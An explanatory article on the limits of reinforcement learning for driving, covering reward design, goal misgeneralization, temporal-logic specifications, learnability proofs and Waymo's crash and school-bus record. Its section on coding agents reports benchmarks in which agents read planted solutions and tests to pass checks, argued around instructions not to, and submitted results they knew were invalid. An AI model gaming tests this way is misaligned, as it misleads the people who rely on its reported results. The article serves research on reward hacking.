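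This design closes the loophole at the lights, but on the scale given in the paper it still fails Knox and colleagues' check. A car that collides loses 1 point plus whatever it could have earned on the rest of the route, so a car that crashes halfway keeps 49 points, while a parked car gets none. The total loss also shrinks during the trip, from about 51 points at the halfway mark to 2 points when only 1% of the route is left. Jaeger and colleagues kept the extra penalty small so that, early in training, agents would not be punished for starting to drive.

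Other recent reward functions also penalize collisions lightly. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for a collision and can continue afterwards, so reaching the goal after one collision still earns more than staying put. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Based on those two numbers alone, driving earns more on average than staying parked unless more than 62% of trips end in such a collision. Safe RL methods usually add a separate limit on risk, so that agent may be much more careful than its reward alone would make it.

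### Exploiting a flaw in the reward

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

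Researchers call this reward hacking, though Knox and colleagues object that the term blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with formally defining a reward function as hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward, which measures what people want. The textbook adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree by this definition.

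*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes agents that were trained to drive simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane that led into the junction. Some agents moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through on red without a penalty. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed in one model. Most of the others happened because the test counted violations differently from the training reward.

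Sisask and colleagues also gave no penalty for running stop signs, because their map did not distinguish them from the more common yield signs. Their agents stopped at a stop sign only when another vehicle was approaching. It is harder to predict whether an agent will exploit the loophole at red lights. As far as the researchers know, an earlier system, Gigaflow, handled red lights in nearly the same way, yet its agent ran very few of them. Good behaviour in one training run therefore doesn't show that the reward is free of loopholes.

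### How often coding agents do it

Coding agents are language-model agents that write and run programs. When the training reward depends on automatic tests, an agent can earn it by solving the problem or by getting the tests to pass in some other way.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured this in 89 realistic tasks. The researchers added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each task, then recorded every time an agent opened one of those files, so no person or other model had to judge what the agent did. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent opened the files, broken down by what the researchers had told it.

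| Agent | No instruction | Warned that an unintended shortcut may exist | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column overstates deliberate rule-breaking. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not expressly forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user what it had read and offered to redo the work. But the researchers counted only the shortcuts they had planted, so the agents may have used others.

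The vague warning is the most realistic condition, because developers rarely know in advance which shortcuts exist. It roughly halved the rate for four agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the warning than without it. Naming the forbidden files worked much better, but even an exact rule can have a loophole. After being told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it had already run the files and that the instruction did not forbid running them.

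The rates also depend heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of these agents on two benchmarks from 2025. The agents cheated in 78% to 100% of cases on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the written task, but in at most 2% on EvilGenie. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Instructions to produce valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

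All these benchmarks test finished agents, so they cannot show that RL caused the behaviour. *SimHack* (2026) provides more direct evidence by tracking behaviour step by step during 325 RL training runs on coding problems. The point at which detectable cheating began depended on the agent's initial tendency to cheat, the training settings and chance. Cheating began sooner when the agent made more attempts at each problem, and it was worse when easy problems came before hard ones. Developers can therefore influence reward hacking through the way they train, even if they leave the reward unchanged.

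### Learning a different goal

Even if the reward contains no mistake, the agent can learn the wrong goal when another goal would have earned the same reward throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned its reward by reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training.

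The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, where the coin had always been in training. The agent failed less often when the researchers moved the coin in some training levels, because going to the end no longer always earned the reward.

A self-driving car could earn a high reward in training and still fail to stop for a school bus. Suppose that in every training scene, a bus with flashing lights had children standing beside it. The policies "stop for flashing lights" and "stop for children beside a bus" would earn the same reward. If the children were still inside the bus, a car following the second policy would drive past. A larger penalty for passing the bus would not help, because the agent never received that penalty in training. The designers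 would need to include scenes that separate the two policies, which they could do only if they had thought of the difference.

CoinRun is a simple game, and the experiment does not show how often this happens in real vehicles. Like the other possible causes of an illegal pass, a wrong goal would not be visible on video.

### Requirements that a reward on single steps cannot express

In theory, the school-bus requirement can be written as a reward. If a model has finitely many states and some policy never violates the requirement, a large enough penalty per violation ensures that every best policy never violates it either. But it is hard to find that penalty, recognise the bus and learn the best policy.

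Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some requirements cannot be expressed by rewarding single steps, because no such reward makes all the acceptable policies, and only those, optimal.

Limits on average risk are an example. Suppose that a robotaxi can take a fast road, with a collision risk of 2 in a million per trip, or a slow road with no risk. Its operator wants the quickest trips possible, provided that the average risk is no more than 1 in a million. The right policy is to take the fast road on half of the trips, chosen at random. But any reward function gives each road an expected score:

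- If the fast road scores higher, the best policy always takes it and breaks the limit.
- If the slow road scores higher, the car never uses the fast one and its trips take longer than necessary.
- If the scores are equal, every mixture is equally good, including one that always takes the fast road.

The designers could add a trip counter to the state and reward the car for alternating between the roads. That would work, but only because they had worked out the solution themselves and written it into the reward.

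Other requirements depend on the whole drive. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, score a drive against a logical formula, which their method can do only after the drive ends. If the rule is to always keep a safe distance, the score depends on the worst moment. If rewards for single steps were added up instead, many comfortable moments could compensate for one near miss. Designers can sometimes solve this by adding memory to the state, such as the closest distance so far, but this makes the learning problem larger.

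### Do human feedback and learned rewards close the gap?

Supporters of RL can reply that the reward need not be written entirely by hand, because a model can learn one from people's comparisons of drives. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for using such comparisons. In the study, 11 RL practitioners set eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. Six of them saw a score, updated after every change, for how well their reward agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of landings. Agents trained on those six rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five.

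The improvement was large, but the sample was small and the results varied widely within each group. Even with the help, the practitioners changed the weights 44 times on average, and their agents missed the pad in more than a third of attempts. Driving on public roads involves many more goals than landing on a pad.

Comparisons also do little to fix the size of a penalty. In the standard method, a model learns rewards under which the probability that a person prefers drive A to drive B is

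P(A over B) = e^G(A) / (e^G(A) + e^G(B))

If A scores 10 points more than B, this probability is above 99.99%. So people who always choose a safe wait over a collision would give almost the same answers whether the collision scored 10 points less or 10,000 points less. But in the school-bus example, that difference determines whether the car takes a 1 in 357 chance of a collision. Muslimani and colleagues propose a different way to learn the reward, but in the idealised case their theorem covers, any reward that ranks the drives correctly is equally good. To show how much worse a collision is, people would have to compare risks as well as finished drives, for example a guaranteed delay against a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a child, and few people can judge such small chances reliably.

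Feedback can still improve driving. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a driving model trained by RL with human ratings as part of the reward. This training halved how often the car left the road in one simulator. The model scored above the human reference on the scenes whose ratings were used for its reward, but the paper warns that this does not show it drives better than a human in general. On separate test scenes, its score rose only from 7.78 to 7.91.

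Recorded human driving can help too, though more is not always better. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained on 100 simulated maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training cut this to 16.8%, but adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Agents trained on 10,000 maps without any human driving caused collisions in 3.2% of tests.

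A learned critic like Waymo's can judge far more drives than people can, but it may make mistakes. If it fails to detect stop arms at dusk, passing a school bus at dusk will earn a higher reward than waiting, and training will make the agent pass more often. Even 99% average accuracy would offer limited protection, because RL searches for behavior that the critic scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. Knox and colleagues add that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what the true reward should be. For a rule as clear as the one about school buses, the designers do know, and they could specify it directly instead of hoping that it will be learned from ratings.

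## Can the learner be given the requirement itself?

Designers can write a rule such as "never pass a stopped school bus with flashing lights" in temporal logic and have a program turn it into a reward. They then don't have to choose the size of every penalty by hand, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will follow the rule. Two groups of researchers proved in 2021 that for rules meant to hold forever, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of trials fixed in advance. Weaker guarantees are possible if the rule covers a limited time or if the designers know more about the environment.

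### The school-bus rule as a formula

Most of this research uses linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula combines simple statements, each true or false at a given moment, with symbols for time: G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The school-bus rule needs two statements. "Flashing" is true when the bus ahead is stopped with its red lights flashing, and "passing" is true when the car is moving past it. The rule is then

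G (flashing → ¬passing)

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", so the formula reads "always, if the bus is stopped with its lights flashing, the car is not passing". To rule out a car that never moves again, the designers add that it must eventually arrive (∧ means "and"):

G (flashing → ¬passing) ∧ F arrived

Software can convert such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states depending on which statements are true. This formula needs three states: "under way", "arrived" and "violated". *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) calls a state like "violated" a sink, because nothing the agent does afterwards can satisfy the formula. The paper's method gives a positive reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state, such as "arrived", and no reward otherwise.

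In this short run, the trip ends on arrival and the reward for arriving is 1 point:

| Second | What happens | True statements | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car stops behind the bus | flashing | under way | 0 |
| 2 | The car waits | flashing | under way | 0 |
| 3 | The lights go off | none | under way | 0 |
| 4 | The car passes the bus | passing | under way | 0 |
| 5 | The car reaches its destination | arrived | arrived | 1 |

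If the car had passed in second 2, "flashing" and "passing" would both have been true and the automaton would have moved to "violated". The car would then have received no reward, even if it had reached its destination. Without discounting, the expected reward of a policy therefore equals the probability that a trip satisfies the formula, and the designers don't have to set a penalty.

The policy receives the automaton's state together with the ordinary state. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call this a product construction in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The automaton works as a memory. In a case like the one behind Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, it would stay in the state "ordered to stop" even while something blocked the cameras' view of the police officer.

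The automaton is only as reliable as the statements it receives. If it had received the wrong "No" that the remote assistance agent gave in Austin, it would have treated "flashing" as false and recorded a legal pass.

### Discounting changes which policy is best

Most RL algorithms maximise a discounted return, which again lets the agent trade safety for time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bus has its amber warning lights on. If the car passes now, there is a 20% chance that the bus stops and its red lights come on during the pass. If the car waits 30 seconds, it can certainly pass legally. Waiting therefore raises the probability of satisfying the formula from 0.8 to 1. But with γ = 0.99 per second, a reward 30 seconds later is worth only 0.74 as much, so the agent passes. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the agent wait, but it would still pass if the risk were below 3%.

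Alur and colleagues proved that this problem has no general solution. For any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history of the run, there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest reward is not the one most likely to satisfy an "always" or "eventually" rule. Some conversions work once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the transition probabilities, which the designers usually don't know.

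Scoring a policy by its long-run average reward avoids this. If the agent gets 1 point for every step at which it has not yet broken the rule, a run that never breaks the rule has a long-run average of 1, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of obeying the rule. But the long-run average depends entirely on the infinite future, and a learning algorithm has data from only a finite number of steps.

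### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

Some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for discounted rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N steps of experience, the algorithm produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since nobody knows them beforehand.

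Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give this guarantee for all safety specifications, which require that something never happen. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) independently proved a more general result in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. PAC learning is possible for an LTL formula if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. The school-bus formula doesn't meet this condition, because after any number of legal steps the car could still pass a bus illegally.

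Both proofs use pairs of environments that are almost identical. For example, suppose a car must never roll forward and can hold itself still with brake A or brake B. In the first environment, A never slips and B slips with a tiny probability p each second. In the second, the probabilities are swapped. A policy that always uses the brake that never slips is certain to obey the rule, while one that always uses the other brake is certain to break it eventually, however small p is, because the rule has no time limit.

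The agent can tell the two environments apart only if it sees a slip. In N seconds of testing, the chance of seeing one is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, that is about 1%. Otherwise the agent has to guess, and no way of guessing is right more than half of the time in both environments. A longer test would help for this value of p, but for every N that the designers fix in advance there is a smaller p that defeats it. For a similar pair of environments, Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

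N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 5%, the agent needs at least 2,300 steps if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. As p approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of steps needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

This result doesn't apply to discounted rewards because they give so little weight to the distant future. If a slip loses 1 point, p is one in a million and γ is 0.99, always using the bad brake reduces the discounted total by only about 0.0001 points on average. Both brakes are then nearly optimal, so the algorithm's guarantee holds whichever one it picks, even though the bad brake is certain to slip eventually.

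Alur and colleagues call this a difference in robustness. With discounted rewards, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause only a small loss. They give an example with an "always" rule in which an arbitrarily small error makes the best policy for the estimated environment certain to fail in the real one.

These are worst-case results over all possible environments. A trained car may still follow the rule, but a given amount of training can't by itself guarantee that it will.

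### Promises that remain possible

Real cars don't wait forever, and PAC learning becomes possible again if the rule covers a fixed number of steps. Suppose the car with two brakes must hold still for one hour, and the designers accept up to a 0.1% chance of a slip. Slip probabilities below about one in 3.6 million per second then no longer matter, and the lower bound becomes about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days, of waiting.

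A simulator can easily supply that much experience, but this example has only two brakes. The number of steps needed grows with the number of states, and a car's camera can produce far too many different images to treat each as a state. If the experience comes from a simulator, the guarantee also applies only to the simulator. For example, an agent can't learn how a real brake slips from a simulated brake that never does.

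Knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities also helps. Suppose an engineer can show that a brake either never slips or slips at least once every 10,000 seconds on average. About 30,000 seconds without a slip then show, with 95% confidence, that it never does. Such a bound would be hard to justify for traffic, because nobody can rule out important events even rarer than Cruise's unusual collision in San Francisco.

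Yang and colleagues list two further options. An algorithm can work within a time budget and report how close to optimal its policy is, but the reported range may run all the way from best to worst. Researchers can also replace the formula with a softer version that gives less weight to the distant future. Yang and colleagues conjecture that some of these versions are PAC-learnable, but the best policy for a softer version may not be the best for the original formula.

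The strongest assumption is a complete model of the surroundings. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, used one for a simulated car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. They required the car to reach its goal without a collision (¬collision U goal) with a probability above 0.9999. For each situation and action, they computed the highest probability of success that any later behaviour could achieve. Much like a shield, this restricted the agent to actions above the threshold, both during training and afterwards. If no action met the threshold, the agent fell back on a cautious one, such as braking hard.

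In 10,000 simulations with another car and a pedestrian, an agent that had learned only from rewards and collision penalties crashed in 0.96% of runs. The restricted agent never crashed, but it took 28 steps on average to complete the turn instead of 22. Raising the collision penalty was not an adequate substitute for the restriction, because at the highest penalty the unrestricted agent stayed where it was.

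At 95% confidence, the absence of crashes is consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.03%, three times the permitted rate, so it doesn't confirm the 0.9999 figure. The guarantee therefore depends on the calculation. Bouton and colleagues stress that the model must be conservative for the result to hold in the real world. For this test, they worked out the permitted actions separately for the car and the pedestrian, then combined them.

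Another weakness is that the calculation rates each action as if the car would behave as safely as possible from then on. If the car instead took a risk just under the limit at each of 28 steps, its total risk could approach 0.28%.

### Finding the best policy eventually

An algorithm can also be guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) proved such a guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* for specifications that require the agent to reach a goal at some point. They add that learning from any LTL formula can be reduced to a problem of this form.

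Their algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability in the environment and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k the guess is 1/2ᵏ, and the tolerance and the permitted failure probability have the same value. In every stage, the algorithm runs simulations, updates a partial model of the environment and computes the best policy for that model. The proof has three steps:

- At some stage the guess falls to or below the true smallest probability. With enough simulations, each later policy is then within the tolerance, except with probability 1/2ᵏ.
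- Later the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, so any policy within the tolerance must be the best one.
- The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, which implies that only finitely many stages fail. After some stage, every policy is the best one.

This is stronger than ordinary convergence, which only requires the policies to approach the best one. But the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached the final stage. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the guess isn't low enough until stage 20, and until then the algorithm may keep producing the same wrong policy. Engineers who stop at stage 10 because the policy no longer changes have no guarantee for the policy they put in the car.

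Palasamudram and colleagues give a formula for the smallest possible gap between the best policy and the second-best, but it is extremely conservative. For an environment with ten states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, the formula gives a safe stage of 193, where the tolerance is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

In practice the algorithm was much faster. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy settled at stage 2 in the median case. The researchers could tell that it had settled because they knew the right answers, but engineers facing a new environment do not know them.

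The algorithm also calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal, and a narrow gap between them would come closest to a certificate. On one benchmark, in which several processes compete for shared resources, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The bounds also depend on the guess, because the algorithm uses it to decide whether a simulation is stuck in a loop. If the guess is too high, the algorithm may overlook a rare way out of the loop.

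### Limits on the average cost

Constrained RL keeps the reward for progress and moves safety into a separate condition. The agent looks for the policy that

maximises J(π), subject to C(π) < d

J(π) is the expected discounted reward, as before. C(π) is the expected discounted total of costs counted separately from the reward, such as 1 for every collision, and d is the limit on C(π). The designers no longer have to decide how many seconds of delay a collision is worth. They can also state a limit on average risk, which no reward on single steps could express in the robotaxi example.

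Because the limit applies to an average, it permits rare disasters. Suppose scraping a kerb has a cost of 1, hitting a child has a cost of 10,000, and the limit is 0.011 per trip. One policy scrapes a kerb on 1% of trips. Another never scrapes a kerb but hits a child once in a million trips. Both have an average cost of 0.01, which is within the limit, so the agent will choose the second if it is slightly faster.

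A separate limit for hitting children would rule out this exchange, but any limit above zero still permits violations in proportion to the amount of driving. If the limit is one illegal pass per 1,000 school buses, a fleet that meets 10,000 buses can pass ten of them illegally and still comply. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 per step, a violation after 300 steps counts for only about 5% as much as an immediate one. Forbidding all risk is rarely an option either. Bouton and colleagues point out that every available action may then break the rule when the agent is very uncertain about its surroundings.

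In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) judged safety by the least safe moment of a run instead of by total cost, and used an automaton to give the agent its current subgoals. They tested this on three simulated robots (a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker) with tasks such as "reach the goal and never enter this area". For most tasks, a run succeeded only if it met the whole specification for 1,000 steps.

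On the tasks with a safety rule, the method succeeded in 75.4% of runs on average. With the usual limit on total cost, the same method succeeded in 4.6%, even though the researchers had picked the best of four limits. A run failed if the robot entered a forbidden area or didn't reach its goal, so these figures don't measure how often the robots entered forbidden areas. An older method, which subtracted 1,000 points for every unsafe step, succeeded in no more than 15% of runs with any robot on any of the safety tasks.

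The average also hides large differences between trained policies. In one task, the point robot had to avoid an obstacle only until it reached its first goal, and the success rate was 60%. Given the reported spread, three of the five training runs must have produced a policy that succeeded in every test, and the other two a policy that always failed. At that rate, a developer who trained only once would have a two in five chance of getting a policy that always fails.

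Manganaris and colleagues prove that their method converges in the limit to the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions. Their robots move through continuous space and training stopped after 5 million steps, so the proof doesn't cover the policies they tested. Their safety condition is also an expected value, so a policy could meet it by staying very safe in most runs and breaking the rule in a few.

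They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a storage cabinet without touching the walls. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on the real arm. This is a good sign that the method can work outside a simulator, but 16 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

### Rewriting the specification during training

A specification can be correct and still give the agent too little guidance. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025), the researchers present AutoSpec, a program that rewrites a specification where training gets stuck. The specification lists areas for the agent to reach in order and areas to avoid on the way. When the agent often fails on one leg of the route, AutoSpec examines recorded runs and tries up to four kinds of change:

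- It shrinks the target area or the area in which the agent may move.
- It adds a waypoint.
- It narrows the area from which the leg may start.
- It adds a detour through another area on the list.

In one test, the target area included a blocked room that the agent could not escape. AutoSpec removed the room from the target, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%.

Ambadkar and colleagues proved that every run that satisfies the rewritten specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can't make learning easier by dropping a safety rule. Their proof doesn't establish how often the agent will satisfy either version. In randomly generated mazes of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%. The researchers had set a deliberately high target of 99% for each leg.

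AutoSpec also needs some successful runs. The researchers paired it with a second learning algorithm, which spread its training thinly over the whole maze and never completed several of the legs. AutoSpec then had no basis for a change and reported that it could not make one.

AutoSpec also would not repair a gap in the original specification, such as the one that let an oncoming car drive along the whole length of the school bus. Runs that used this gap would count as successes, so nothing would lead AutoSpec to exclude them.

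### Replacing the automaton with a prediction

Automata can become too large to build, because in the worst case their size grows double-exponentially with the number of simple statements in the formula. No finite automaton can represent a requirement such as "do task A any number of times, then do task B the same number of times", because it would need to count without an upper limit.

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace the automaton with a network, the predictor, that uses the history of the run to estimate the probability that the agent will still satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, which take the place of the automaton's state.

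The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep visiting certain landmarks while avoiding a forbidden one and a second robot. The agent earned 1 point each time it newly satisfied the specification. Its average reward was 0.0905, compared with 0.0724 and 0.0566 for two methods that had access to the automaton. On the counting task, the agent learned to do each task nine times in four of five training runs, but stopped at one in the fifth. The best competing method reached two.

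These results show that the agent learned to complete its tasks more often, but an average reward doesn't show what fraction of runs satisfied the requirement. It also doesn't show how many ended in a collision or in the forbidden area, which a safety engineer would need to know.

The theorem behind the method assumes that the predictor is accurate and that different automaton states lead to clearly different chances of success. Under those assumptions, some policy that uses the predictor's features is as good as the best policy that uses the real automaton. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that policy, or that the best policy satisfies the specification with high probability. The second assumption can also fail early in training. If the agent almost never succeeds, its chance of success is close to zero in every state, so the predictor can learn little about how the states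 differ.

Brozovich and colleagues checked how well the features matched the real automaton by using a simple classifier to identify the automaton's state from the predictor's internal state. The classifier was correct in more than 99.5% of cases on the robot tasks, but in only 94% on the counting task. This accuracy may be enough to earn reward. An explicit automaton has an advantage for a rule that permits no exceptions, because engineers can read it and check every transition, whereas they can only estimate how often the learned features are wrong.

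## What can test miles and safety cases show?

Even when nobody can prove that a car's learned driving system obeys a rule, its makers can count how often it fails. Waymo's driverless cars have covered enough miles to show that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets, but not enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. Their crash record also contains almost no information about how they behave around school buses. Engineers write safety cases to fill such gaps, combining driving records with other evidence in a single argument.

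### How many miles it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose that failures happen independently of each other, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

P(no failure in n miles) = e^(−rn)

If the true accident rate were above 3/n per mile, the chance of driving n miles without an accident would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, and this shortcut is known as the rule of three.

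NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the US death rate in the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 294 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which would reduce the distance to 273 million miles. If the fleet has one death in n miles, the upper bound on its rate rises to about 4.7/n, and it would need 465 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than the 2026 figure.

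In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this argument to self-driving cars. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars to the public.

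Waymo now drives such distances quickly, but as a commercial service. Its driverless total rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million in June, an average of about 4 million miles a week. Much of the evidence about deaths therefore comes after the cars are already sharing the road with the public.

That total is still just short of the distance the rule of three requires, even if no one died over those miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for Waymo, since it includes rural roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

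### Waymo's crash record

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its driverless cars' crashes up to June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published differences and percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
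|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between three serious crashes and 58, even though three is a small count. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends up to about 8.8, which is 85% below 58. Waymo also reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 it would have expected with human drivers.

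Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires, and human drivers' crashes using police reports from the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of such crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74%.

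Waymo's methods have passed peer review, but the company has an interest in the result. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared crash reports from 2021 to 2024 with police records. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they first removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police.

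Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report, but even if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the cars would still have crashed 37% less often than people.

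The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes were reportable may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, compared with Waymo's own figure of 82%. The two comparisons aren't fully independent because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily.

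Critics also question the comparison with average drivers, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In a headline, Streetsblog called the human bar "way too low". Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this problem by comparing Waymo's cars with people driving recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury.

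Robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt, but this can't explain most of the difference in injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much as injury crashes.

### What a good average leaves open

These injury figures don't include the school-bus violations that led to Waymo's recall, because none of them caused a collision. They also don't reflect the problems behind the recalls over closed freeway lanes, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

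Even if some violations did end in crashes, those crashes might not show up in the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped school bus. A fleet that has 190 injury crashes over the same distance, ten of them at stopped school buses, has 81% fewer injury crashes overall but ten times as many at school buses.

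Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests that this happens in practice. He roughly estimates that Waymo breaks the school-bus rule perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, whereas the company has said that it does better than they do. Koopman doesn't show his calculation, so his figure is weak evidence. Settling the matter would require counting the stopped buses each group meets, which crash reports don't record. The number of violations is uncertain too. Austin's school buses carry enforcement cameras, but the reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a violation.

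Such evidence would accumulate slowly. If the designers accept one illegal pass per 100,000 stopped buses, the rule of three requires 300,000 encounters without a violation. If a car meets a stopped bus once every 2,000 miles (another invented figure), a fleet driving 4 million miles a week has 2,000 encounters a week and would need almost three years. The law allows no violations, so a single video of an illegal pass is enough to show that the car fails the legal requirement. Clean encounters can't show that the car will never pass a stopped bus illegally, however many there are.

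During those three years, Waymo would replace the software many times. Koopman argues that if the school-bus violations were new in autumn 2025, earlier miles are weak evidence about them, because different software drove those miles. Waymo's recall report supports his argument, tracing the fault to an August 2025 release that was in broad use for about nine weeks. At its 2026 mileage, the fleet drives 36 million miles in nine weeks. Even with no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about eight times the human average.

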